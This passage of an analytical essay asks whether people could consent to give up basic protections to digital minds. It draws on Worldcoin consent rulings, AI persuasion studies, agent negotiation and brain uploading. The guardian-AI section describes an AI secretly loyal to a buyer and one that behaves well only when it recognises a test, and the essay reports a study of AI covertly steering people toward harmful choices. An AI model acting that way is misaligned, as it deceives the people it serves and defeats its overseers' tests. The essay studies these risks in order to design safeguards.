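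A narrower objection survives, which is that a being of lower rank is still not a thing. The association of people of short stature relied on this objection when it said that everyone would protest if the performer were an animal. Most people rank dogs below humans but would still stop a bar from letting its customers throw one. So even if a human accepted a lower rank, that would not amount to agreeing to be thrown or owned.

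A state's courts could also enforce a trade but give no effect to a demeaning clause in the contract. For example, if a person sold their spare electricity under a contract accepting that humans matter less than the buyer, they would keep the money, but nobody could cite their signature as an admission on behalf of other humans.

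## Consent given to AI systems and their makers

Someone can fully understand a contract and still not have agreed to it freely. The other side may have offered so much that a poor person could hardly refuse, or may be too persuasive for the signer to resist. A rich digital mind could have both advantages. No such digital mind exists yet, but a technology company has paid people in several countries to have their eyes scanned, and courts and regulators have had to decide whether those people really consented.

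### Fifty dollars for an iris scan

World, formerly Worldcoin, issues proof that a person is human. The person looks into a device called the Orb, which photographs their eyes and face and turns the pattern of the iris into a code. If nobody has registered that code before, they get a World ID, which they can use to show websites that they are a unique person and not a bot. Sam Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the system. In many countries, new members have received World's cryptocurrency as a reward.

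In Kenya, the reward for registering with Worldcoin was worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination* reports that more than 350,000 people registered within a week of the launch. An official quoted in Ronda's *NPC halts TFH biometrics collection* (2025) put the payment in the Philippines at between 2,000 pesos (about $36) and $100, and counted 31 collection points. In Brazil, the company concentrated its scanning points in poorer outskirts. It told the reporter in Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025) that it planned to develop the technology and sell it to third parties.

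Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, banned the payments in January 2025 but let the scanning continue. Its *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (2025) gives the reasoning. Brazilian law requires consent to be free and informed, and the regulators thought that money might often be a person's main or only reason for agreeing, leading them to give little thought to the risks. The regulators considered the choice less free the more economic pressure a person was under. The ban was provisional, and they kept it in place while they investigated the company further.

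In May 2025 a Kenyan judge, Roselyne Aburili, went further in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). She held that the consent was not free, specific or informed, and ordered the companies to destroy the data within seven days. She thought poor people might find the tokens irresistible, but the payment was only one of many faults. The companies had not properly assessed the privacy risks, and their local agents had often installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf. The groups that brought the case had also argued that nobody can waive a constitutional right, but the judge based her findings on the quality of the consent.

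In October 2025, the Philippine regulator ordered the company to stop all processing. It said that when compensation compromises consent, consent "ceases to be a genuine expression of choice" (Fox Rothschild, *Philippines Data Protection Authority Biometric Data Is Not for Sale*, 2025). A local operator replied, "We don’t store, sell, or purchase biometric data" (Daily Tribune, *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order*, 2025), and the company prepared to ask for reconsideration. Colombia permanently closed World's operation and ordered it to delete the iris codes. That decision became final in June 2026 (Moss, *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*, 2026).

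Spain has not decided whether people can freely consent to biometric data collection in return for a reward. Its regulator, the AEPD, imposed a three-month ban on Worldcoin's data collection over scans of minors, poor information for users and the lack of a way to withdraw consent, according to Forkast's *Spain hits pause on Worldcoin’s data collection over privacy concerns*. In January 2026 the company announced that it would return, offering users benefits such as digital subscriptions instead of tokens. The regulator responded with a formal warning, and the company postponed the relaunch. But AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) is mostly about how the company handles biometric data, and makes no finding on whether consent given for a reward is free.

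### Is paid consent free?

Payment alone cannot make consent unfree. Few people would go to work without pay, and that doesn't make their employment contracts void. The Colombian regulator came close to saying otherwise when it declared that consent to biometric processing "cannot be conditioned on economic incentives that affect a person’s will", since every successful incentive affects somebody's will.

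The Brazilian reasoning is more careful because it treats freedom as a matter of degree, but it implies that the same $50 offer could be fair to a lawyer and unfair to the lawyer's cleaner. A regulator can hardly check every customer's income, and the ANPD stopped the payments to everyone. As a result, some poor people who wanted the money and did not mind the scan could not get it.

A better reason for the ban is that hardly any seller could know what they were selling. People can replace a stolen password but not an iris, and many participants did not clearly understand the company's purposes. A scan of a whole brain would be even harder to take back. This reason applies to rich sellers as well as poor ones. It also explains why a regulator might worry more about a $50 scan than a $50 warehouse shift, because the worker can judge the shift by the end of the day.

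In effect, Brazil made the scans market-inalienable, since people could still give World their iris code but could not sell it. One way the company tried to get around the ban was to stop relying on consent and justify the processing as fraud prevention, which the ANPD refused to allow in March 2025. If the regulator had agreed, it would no longer have mattered whether payment had undermined the consent.

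The company's second proposal was to pay people for recruiting friends instead of for their own scans. A new member would wait 24 hours, send out invitations, and receive tokens when a friend completed a scan. The ANPD's technical staff thought this separated payment from consent, but its directors disagreed because the payment still depended on collecting somebody's biometric data. They had reason to be suspicious, since a friend who hopes to be paid may be more persuasive than a company. A state that banned digital minds from buying votes would have to watch for the same arrangement, in which a buyer pays people for bringing in their neighbours' votes, not for their own.

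### Selling proof of being human

A World ID is supposed to distinguish humans from machines, but its owner can sell it. In May 2023 the Chinese crypto outlet BlockBeats reported that online traders were offering verified accounts for as little as $30, using scans from people in poorer countries. In September 2024 Singapore's government told parliament that police were investigating seven people suspected of running a business in World accounts and tokens. These reports show that a trade existed, but not how many accounts were sold.

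The sellers may have thought they were giving up very little, because the credential then had few uses apart from collecting tokens. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes new tools that extend its use to banks and to AI agents acting for people. If a state ever relied on such a credential to decide who receives a guaranteed income or a vote, anyone who had sold theirs for $30 would have sold access to these basic protections before knowing that the credential would control it.

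Suppose the state pays each verified human $13,500 a year, as in Altman's estimate for his proposed fund. A digital mind that had bought 10,000 accounts at $30 each would have spent $300,000 and could collect $135 million a year. If each account also carried a vote, it would have 10,000 votes. Nobody who understood this would sell for $30, but people sold their accounts before any such payments or votes existed.

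Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a remedy for the sale of credentials in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023). Anyone who has registered should be able to return for another scan, which cancels the old credential and issues a new one. A buyer then has little reason to pay much, because the seller can cancel the credential the next day. The secret ballot discourages vote buyers in a similar way. The remedy requires scanning points that people can easily reach, so it is unavailable in a country that has closed them all.

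Singal also describes liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. These make it harder to sell an account outright, because the buyer needs the seller's face each time. The seller could still rent out the account and appear on request, but that is less dangerous because the seller can refuse each time.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

A buyer that cannot pay people for their consent might persuade them to give it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online, either with another person or with OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human of moving someone towards its side, which means it was more persuasive in about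 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it was about as persuasive as a person.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on about 77,000 people in Britain for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added little. The methods that worked best also tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate. Personal details, which mattered so much in the smaller study, may therefore not be the main danger.

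An experiment with money at stake is a little closer to a contract than one about political opinions. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), gave 1,242 Americans a quiz with a bonus for correct answers. A chat partner, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned a bonus for succeeding, tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. People gave the answer their partner pushed 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. When Claude pushed wrong answers, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points compared with people who took the quiz alone, roughly twice the fall with human persuaders. When Claude pushed right answers, accuracy rose by about 12 points.

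In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues had 233 participants discuss a financial or an emotional problem with an AI system that either advised them neutrally or secretly tried to push them towards a harmful option. In the financial problems, 62% of those with the manipulative adviser moved towards the harmful option, compared with 36% of those with the neutral one. The sample was small, and because the problems were imaginary, participants had no money at stake.

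None of the participants in these studies was considering a lifelong contract. Someone considering one would probably take days to decide and ask a friend, and might hear from people who regretted signing. The experimental results would carry over only if such precautions do little, or if a digital mind that had known a person for years would be persuasive enough to overcome them. The second possibility is plausible, given that the studies used 2023 to 2025 models in short conversations, but nobody has tested it. If AI persuaders' advantage depended mainly on people not taking a question seriously, it might even disappear when the stakes were high.

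Even a small persuasive effect could matter if the offer reached many people. Suppose a digital mind invites 100 million people to exchange their liberty for lifelong support, and 1% would accept after reading the terms alone. If conversation raises this to 1.5%, another 500,000 people sign. Their contracts would look the same as those of the million who would have signed anyway, and a tribunal that interviewed them all might be unable to tell the two groups apart.

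A ban on persuasion would be too broad, because the same persuasive ability that lowered quiz scores also raised them. Someone about to sell a lifetime income for a tenth of its value needs a persuasive adviser. It matters most whom the adviser works for, and a person can't always tell from the conversation.

### Better bargains for people with better agents

People may also let AI agents negotiate for them. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic set up a market in which its Claude models bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of its employees, who each had a budget of $100. The agents asked their clients what they wanted, then haggled with one another and made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total.

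Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some employees had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger model got sellers two to three dollars more per item and saved buyers about as much, on items that averaged about $20. The people with the weaker model did not notice, and rated their deals about as fair as the others did.

The participants worked for an AI company and were trading small items with colleagues, so they had little reason to check prices. Someone selling a protection would have more reason to check but would find it harder, because a permanent vote, unlike a used bicycle, has no market price. In the earlier example of the woman selling her lifetime income, any price between $67,000 and $246,000 left both sides better off by their own estimates. A better agent could therefore move the price by more than $100,000 within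 the range both sides would accept, and the woman might be quite satisfied with $70,000.

Microsoft researchers found another weakness in Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents shopped for customers. The agents tended to take the first acceptable offer, so speed helped sellers much more than quality did. No humans took part, and designers could presumably train the habit away. Until then, a digital mind that made its offer first might get an agent to give up a person's protection for little in return, even if better offers were coming.

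Failure to notice a bad deal is a particular problem for revocable waivers, because the power to change one's mind protects people only if they find out that something is wrong. A state that allowed revocable deals with digital minds might therefore need to publish the prices other people received, so that a person could see when theirs was low.

### Consent that keeps the right to a human

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, people who consent to a decision made by a machine alone keep some protections against it. The article gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly serious effects, as refusing a loan can. A company can still make these decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In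 the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a woman who applies for a loan online can agree to let software decide. If it rejects her, she can ask for someone at the bank to review her case. In Feinberg's terms, she has waived her right to a human decision-maker. She can withdraw her consent for future decisions. She doesn't have to ask for human review, but Article 22 gives her no way to give up the right to it.

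The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the article broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score, so a lender can't easily avoid the rules by having an employee pass on the result. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data.

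In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would begin with the conditions under which companies may use fully automated decisions, instead of a person's right not to be subject to them. It would also allow a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. People would keep the right to human review. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt it. If they do, companies will need people's consent less often, and the review afterwards will matter more. Britain has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies make most such decisions without consent but keeps the right to contest them.

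Human review of automated decisions has weaknesses that a digital mind would make worse. The reviewer usually works for the company whose decision is in dispute, and may approve whatever the machine decided. A reviewer who understands far less than the machine may also replace good decisions with bad ones. But even a mediocre reviewer can notice when the software has confused two people with the same name.

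Under the rule, a person who accepts the first of the four offers could follow a digital mind's instructions but would keep the right to appeal any of them to a human who does not work for the digital mind. That human would need the power to end the arrangement as well as to overturn a single instruction, because otherwise someone who won one appeal would still have to obey the next instruction.

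### Guardian AIs

Human review comes after the decision, which is too late for someone who has already given something up permanently. To protect people earlier, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest stricter standards for informed consent and limits on people's exposure to AI systems with extreme powers of persuasion. People might have to deal with such systems through special interfaces or with the help of "guardian AIs", which could evaluate the other system's arguments. Developers might also have to hold back the most persuasive systems until more precise defences exist.

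Bostrom and Shulman leave the details open. A stricter standard might borrow the waiting periods and independent assessors proposed for paid kidney donors. A special interface could limit a digital mind to a written offer in a fixed format, with no conversation and no knowledge of the reader's history. This would remove most of the effects measured in the persuasion experiments, because the reader would not be arguing with anyone. It would not prevent an excessive payment, because a written offer can still include one.

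A guardian AI could also point out a misleading claim or compare the price with what others received. But a person who cannot judge the persuader seems equally unable to judge the guardian. If the guardian is secretly loyal to the buyer, its approval makes matters worse, because the person will lower their defences. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge much of this difficulty, noting that people would find it hard to verify that an AI system is trustworthy even when it is, especially if it is capable of sophisticated strategic thinking.

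They discuss a similar problem with treaty bots. If the cleverer party builds the bot, that party could hide something in it that the other cannot detect. The less clever party could build the bot and let the other inspect it, but may lack the skill to make it capable enough. A human choosing a guardian would be the less clever party. A guardian simple enough for the person to understand might be too weak to counter the buyer's persuader, while a stronger one would have to come from somebody the person trusts.

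Patients already manage a version of this problem. Few can judge a surgeon's technique, but they can find out whether the surgeon has a licence and who pays the bill. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that non-experts could rely on chains of trust, in which each person trusts an authority that can verify an AI system. A state could license guardians, test them on contracts whose flaws the examiners already know, and forbid buyers to supply or pay for guardians. A dishonest guardian might behave well whenever it recognised a test, so the examiners would have to make the tests look like real offers.

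Several guardians would protect a person better than one if they made different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly approves one bad contract in ten. Three with independent errors would unanimously approve only one bad contract in a thousand. If all three came from the same developer and shared the same flaw, they could unanimously approve as many as one in ten, which is no safer than a single guardian.

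The guardian's powers also matter. If the person can overrule it, a skilled persuader will concentrate on getting them to do so. If they can't, they gain protection from one powerful AI system by accepting the authority of another. One compromise would let guardians delay a contract but not forbid it. A month's delay does little harm when someone is selling spare electricity, and it gives them time to talk to people the buyer has not reached. But a month may be too short to undo years of persuasion when the contract lasts a lifetime.

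## Being uploaded in exchange for one's protections

Under the fourth offer, a digital mind pays for someone to become an upload, or emulated brain, if they give up the floor protections of a biological human. Death ends any contract a human makes about their own life, however bad the terms, but an upload might last for centuries, and whoever controls its computer could copy it, change it or switch it off. Philosophers also disagree about whether the upload bound by the contract would be the same person as the human who signed it.

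### What brain emulation can do in late 2026

No one has uploaded a person, or even a fly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal processes that cause a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only matches the behaviour. A chatbot trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If a friend asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or say it didn't remember.

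To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring down to single synapses, the junctions between neurons. They make such maps by chemically preserving a dead brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. The largest human sample mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked the maps of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Storing the images of a whole human brain would take at least two billion terabytes.

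Brain mapping is much further along in flies. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Enthusiasts soon had virtual flies playing video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains why this is not uploading. The map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how strong or fast each connection is, so programmers have to guess the rest or adjust it until the model works. One virtual fly that seemed to play a music game had learned a single track and could not play others.

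Even simulations of the roundworm, which has 302 neurons, are imperfect and cover only a few of its behaviours, according to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025). Stanford University plans to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. A model trained this way might predict a brain's responses without reproducing their causes.

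This distinction would matter to anyone who accepted the fourth offer. A dishonest buyer could scan a customer's brain, train a chatbot on the customer's messages and run the chatbot instead of an upload. The customer, the only person with a reason to complain, would be dead, and the chatbot would insist that the upload had worked.

### What the contract would take away

A person who signs an uploading contract could lose their biological life, their legal standing, and their control over what happens to the upload. Only the loss of biological life follows from the technology, because today's scanning methods require a dead brain. If a future scanner left the brain intact, the human would keep all their protections, and only the upload could lose any under the contract.

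Of the protections a person could lose by being uploaded, legal standing is the easiest to overlook. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. The law recognises natural persons, such as human beings, as having rights because of what they are, whereas it creates fictional persons, such as companies. In most countries, recognition as a natural person brings the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery. That recognition normally begins when the state registers a birth and ends when it issues a death certificate.

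Someone whose brain the scanner destroyed would therefore probably be legally dead, and every jurisdiction that has ruled on the question treats AI systems as objects. Unless a state changed its rules beforehand, the upload could wake up as the property of whoever owned the computer, even if the contract had no clause giving up the person's rights.

A buyer might offer to put the upload inside a company of its own. The company could hold property, sign contracts and sue. But a company's owners can sell it or close it down, and doing so does not count as slavery or murder. An upload with the moral claims of a human would therefore need the legal personhood of a natural person.

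Control over copying, editing and deletion matters just as much. Bostrom and Shulman warn that the owner of a private computer could create, imprison, mistreat or copy digital minds without anyone seeing, and suggest that society may need something like child protection services for them. Whoever controls deletion can threaten to kill an upload, and can also refuse to let it die, so an upload, unlike a human, can't count on its misery ending.

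Some human protections would need new equivalents for an upload. It would need electricity instead of food, and protection against tampering instead of protection against bodily injury. Exchanging guaranteed food for guaranteed electricity gives up nothing important, so a person could reasonably agree to that part of the offer.

### Consent to dying

Some legal systems already accept a person's consent to death. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, in force since 1997, lets a doctor prescribe lethal drugs to an adult who is likely to die within six months and has asked for them more than once. The patient must take the drugs without help. Roughly a third of the people who received a prescription never used it. In Canada, a doctor or nurse may give the drugs, but must normally ask for consent again just before doing so. Since 2021, patients close to death who expect to lose the capacity to consent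 have been able to waive this final consent in writing. The waiver lapses if the patient refuses or resists the drugs, even by a sound or gesture.

A state could apply the same rules to destructive scanning. In 2018 the start-up Nectome took refundable deposits of $10,000 from people who wanted it to preserve their brains for possible uploading later. It planned to put terminally ill customers under general anaesthesia and pump in preservatives, which would kill them. It hoped California's assisted-dying law would allow this.

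Uploading is easiest to justify when the customer is already dying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that uploading works and counts as survival, and that a successful upload would live for 100 years. The expected gain is ten years. A woman with six months to live risks half a year for it, which many people would think a good bet. A healthy man of thirty risks about fifty years, and would do better to wait until he is ill, by which time the technology will probably have improved.

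Oregon law also voids any contract term that would affect whether a person asks for the drugs or withdraws the request. By the same principle, a buyer could not enforce an uploading contract against someone who changed their mind before the scan.

Assisted-dying laws offer no guidance on what happens afterwards, because an assisted death leaves nobody for a contract to bind. The worst mistake in assisted dying is to end a life that the patient would have wanted to continue. Uploading adds the danger of starting a long life on terrible terms, which a person does not accept just by consenting to die.

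### Is the upload the same person?

Bostrom and Shulman think a human can survive uploading, much as a patient survives a coma and later wakes up. They think the same about moving a mind from one computer to another.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out arguments for and against surviving an upload in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In one argument for survival, surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain every month with circuits that do exactly the same job. He keeps talking and remembering throughout, and he does not seem to die in any month. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial. If he survived every step, he survived the whole process, and it is hard to see why doing it faster should kill him.

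The opposing argument starts from a scanner that does no damage. It copies a woman's brain, and an upload begins to run. She gets up and goes home, so the upload seems to be somebody else. If the scanner had killed her, the upload would have been exactly the same, so it is hard to see how her death could turn it into her. Chalmers is more confident that a person would survive having their brain replaced gradually than having it destroyed all at once. Today's scanning methods destroy the brain.

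Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people worry too much about whether a replica of them would be the same person. He imagined a machine that records a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. In another version, the machine leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so he has a few days to live and can talk to his replica. Parfit thought there may be no deeper answer to whether the replica is the traveller. He cared more that someone would have the traveller's memories, character and plans, which he considered about as good as ordinary survival. If the machine made two replicas, they couldn't both be the traveller, because they would be two different people, but Parfit didn't think having two successors was nearly as bad as having none.

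Parfit's view gives a dying person more reason to sign, because they need not first prove that the upload will be them. It also makes the contract harder to apply, because a court normally has to identify the person who made a promise to enforce it, while the connections Parfit describes come in degrees and can hold with several successors at once. On its first day, an upload might be as closely connected to the signatory as the signatory was to themselves a day earlier, but after a thousand years it might remember almost nothing of them.

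### Whom the signature binds

If the signatory permanently gave up the upload's liberty, the waiver should fail whether or not the upload is the same person. If it is the same person, the objections to slavery contracts apply. If it is a different person, the signatory gave away somebody else's liberty, as a parent would by selling a child's lifelong labour. A court could therefore refuse to enforce the waiver without deciding who the upload is.

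Debts are harder because the answer does depend on whether the upload is the same person as the human. Suppose uploading costs $500,000 and the human agreed that the upload would repay it from wages. This is an ordinary loan if they are the same person, but otherwise the upload began life owing half a million dollars for a procedure it never requested. One possible compromise comes from inheritance law. In many countries, heirs receive what is left of an estate after its debts are paid, but do not have to cover any shortfall with their own money. Under a similar rule, an upload that took over $200,000 of the human's savings would owe the provider at most $200,000. However, providers would then seldom upload anyone on credit.

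Any time limit in the contract would also have to count both the time the upload experiences and calendar time. For an upload running a thousand times faster than a human brain, Frederick's five-year limit on voluntary slavery would feel like 5,000 years, and three months' notice would feel like 250 years. If the law counted only experienced time, an owner could pause the upload and delay the end of the contract indefinitely.

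An upload could also lose the power to change its mind. Suppose it agrees to work for an employer and may cancel at any time. It cancels on Thursday, and the employer restores the version saved on Wednesday, which remembers agreeing but not cancelling. If the restored version keeps working, it seems to have kept its promise freely. An official record of cancellations, outside the employer's control, would partly solve this, but someone would have to make sure the upload saw it.

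In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), language models wrote 40 constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. None of the 627 clauses addressed whether consent given before a rollback, a rewrite or a fork (splitting one agent into two) still binds whoever exists afterwards. Each constitution came from a session in which one model played six or seven characters, such as an idealist and a libertarian, who debated and voted. All 40 prohibited digital slavery, and 35 contained rules about consent. Thirteen clauses dealt with returning an agent to an earlier state.

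One clause came close by letting agents reverse changes to themselves while keeping "a verifiable chain of cognitive continuity", which assumes that the agent remains the same one throughout. Ricaud and Galushko point out that human rules about consent assume a self that survives what it agreed to. The models may have had little room for such questions in their short debates. Still, they mostly recombined ideas from human law, which has never had to address these questions.

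### One signature, a million workers

Suppose 1,000 uploads are looking for work, and an employer hires only those who give up the right to quit. All but one refuse. The employer hires that one and, with its permission, makes a million copies. If the number of copies can double every hour, this takes 20 hours. There are now 1,001,000 uploads, and 99.9% of them have no right to quit, although 99.9% of the original group refused to give it up.

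Bostrom and Shulman argue that informed consent cannot reliably protect digital minds, even those as capable as a human adult. One reason they give is that, where employers want compliance, one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass without anyone deceiving or threatening it.

Copying defeats most of the safeguards that work for humans, because tribunals, waiting periods and independent advice only make bad agreements rarer. If they reduced the share of people who would accept a terrible contract from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, a buyer that made the offer to 100 million people would still find 1,000 who accept, and it needs only one person to copy. Asking each copy again would not help much either, because exact copies of a willing worker will usually all agree when asked the same question in the same circumstances.

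A defender of the contract could reply that there is only one worker, living a million lives at once. One person's consent to a job covers every day they spend in it, so perhaps it can cover every copy. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. But Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a mind twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If so, a million copies in a miserable job endure a million times as much misery as one copy would, whether they are one person or a million.

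The uploads who refused would also suffer. The trap that Basu describes arises only when many workers sign. If uploads can be copied, one signer can cause the same harm, because the 999 who kept their right to quit would have to compete with a million copies of the one who gave it up.

An employer that controls copying might not need a willing worker to begin with. It could run 10,000 copies of an upload that had refused and try a different argument on each. If one argument in a thousand worked, about ten copies would agree, and the employer could keep those ten and delete the rest. Bostrom and Shulman describe a related danger, in which someone experiments on copies to find a mind's weaknesses and then exploits those weaknesses in every other copy. An upload that has signed away control over copying can therefore lose its other protections without choosing to give them up.

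### Contracts for digital replicas

Actors already make contracts about copies of themselves. During the 2023 Hollywood strike, the actors' union said that studios wanted to scan background performers, pay them for one day and use the scans forever. The studios denied it. Those scans copied faces and voices, which have no interests of their own. But the performers worried, as people considering an upload might, that they would sign once and a copy would do the work from then on.

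California's response, AB 2602, has applied since January 2025. It makes a replica clause unenforceable if the replica would do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, the contract does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated the terms for the performer. A reasonably specific description, or negotiation by a lawyer or union, is therefore enough to keep the clause enforceable under the law.

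The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone an intellectual property right in their own voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). The bill would require online platforms to remove AI-generated replicas that the person portrayed had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Under the version introduced in 2025, living people could license the right for up to ten years at a time but could not sell it. In Feinberg's terms, the right was inalienable during life and could be waived only for fixed terms.

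Both approaches would improve an uploading contract. Under a rule like California's, the buyer could not enforce a clause allowing use of the upload "for any purpose", at least if the person who signed had no adviser. A ten-year limit would be better still, provided it counted the years that the upload experiences.

But these rules protect the performer from how the replica is used, and don't protect the replica itself. They could even harm an upload. Under the 2025 bill, the right passed to a person's heirs at death, and the heirs could then sell it. A right that works like property suits a recording, which cannot object to how its owner uses it. But if a court applied that model to someone whose brain the scanner had destroyed, the family would control the likeness and the upload would have no say over its own face.

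### Checking with an earlier self

Some edits to a mind are hard to undo because they remove the wish to undo them. Suppose an uploaded woman agrees to an edit that makes her more loyal to her employer. If she is unhappy a month later, her new loyalty may stop her from asking to reverse it. Most of the AI-drafted constitutions did little to guard against this. Of 49 clauses on agents changing themselves, 41 made it a right, and only one limited it for the agent's own sake.

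Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state judge the result. The woman would save a copy of herself before the edit. After a month, the copy would wake up, talk to the edited version, see how she was living, and approve or veto the change. This could work well if someone independent kept the copy. If the employer kept it, they could edit it too.

However, a veto that restores the old version would destroy the edited woman's month of experience. If she ran a thousand times faster than a human, that month would have felt like 83 years, so the trial would have to be short and run at ordinary speed. The saved copy is also a mind with interests, so nobody should wake it to give an opinion and then delete it.

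Earlier selves are not always wiser, either. Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates. Because he fears that he will grow more conservative, he signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. In middle age he asks her to revoke it, and she has to choose between his earlier and later wishes. A saved copy would let the younger man argue his own case. That seems reasonable when an edit has damaged the later self's ability to object, but it would be oppressive for ordinary changes of mind, since few people would let their twenty-year-old self overrule them at fifty.

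The check also doesn't protect the compliant worker, because an earlier version of someone who willingly gave up the right to quit would probably approve of that choice too.

### Protecting every copy

A stronger remedy is to give each copy its own protections. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. On that principle, a copy made last night has the same claim to basic protections as the upload it came from. The right to leave and the right not to be deleted would have to be inalienable, because a copy of someone willing to give them up would be willing too.

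A material share for every copy could become very expensive. If each copy needs $100 of electricity and hardware a year, a million copies need $100 million a year. Taxpayers would be paying for one employer's decision, so a state could require whoever makes a copy to fund it in advance. At a return of 5%, $2,000 would provide $100 a year indefinitely, so a million copies would require a deposit of $2 billion. An employer might still find this worthwhile, but every worker would have something to live on if it quit.

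Votes cannot work this way, since anyone who could afford enough copies could buy an election. Bostrom and Shulman accept that copies made illegally in large numbers might have less political power than other minds of the same moral status, so that people have no incentive to make them.

The remaining option is to limit copying. One of the AI-drafted constitutions would let an agent use at most 2% of its daily computing power to copy itself, and would require approval from 70% of a group of designated agents for anything beyond routine maintenance. The approval rule is more useful, because a speed limit that let a population grow by 2% a day would still allow one upload to become about 1,400 in a year and a million in less than two years.

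Any limit on copying needs enforcement, because a person can copy software in private. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to be able to inspect private computers that could run digital minds. They suggest an AI inspector that reports whether it found a crime and then forgets everything else it saw. A strict limit would also restrict uploads who want copies for their own reasons, such as working on two projects at once. A backup that nobody runs creates no one to exploit, so a state could allow backups and require permission only for copies that run.

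### What people would gain

The case for allowing the trade starts with people who are about to die. A ban would preserve a dying woman's vote, income and legal standing only for the few months she has left. If the buyer is the only one who can upload her, the ban may also prevent her from living longer. As with the father of the sick child, a rule meant to protect her could take away her best option.

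Uploading might also offer things that no human life can, and Bostrom and Shulman mention extreme longevity, perfect health and thought many times faster than a human's. Editing could help people break an addiction or keep a promise they care about. People already change themselves through education, therapy, medication and religious conversion, often in ways they cannot fully reverse, and no state requires their younger selves' approval. Someone who values this freedom could fairly resent a law that limited them to slow, traditional ways of changing themselves.

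Faster thought makes the bet more tempting for healthy people. If the thirty-year-old's upload ran a thousand times faster than his brain, its 100 years would feel like 100,000. Even a 10% chance of that gives him 10,000 expected years, against the fifty he would risk. Few people would accept a 90% risk of dying at thirty for any prize, and he doesn't need to, because he could make the same bet at eighty. A buyer who wanted him sooner would have to make the offer expire, which a state could prevent by requiring such offers to stay open for life.

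These benefits are reasons to allow uploading, but they don't show that the upload has to lose its protections. It can live longer and think faster without anyone else owning it or controlling its copies. The provider's best argument is that it needs some return on an expensive procedure, but an upload could often provide one without giving up anything permanently. For example, it could sell its surplus electricity month by month. If it needed almost none of a monthly share of 10,000 kilowatt-hours, it would earn about $18,000 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and could pay off a $500,000 fee in 28 years, ignoring interest. The provider would have to wait for its money and trust the upload to pay, as lenders to humans do.

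## What the cases have in common, and which rules they support

The eight cases differ in who gets hurt besides the person who gives something up, and in what it takes to stop the bargain. The table compares them on five questions.

| Case | Can the person take it back? | Was the consent free? | Who else suffers, and how? | What does a ban cost? | How does a ban work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
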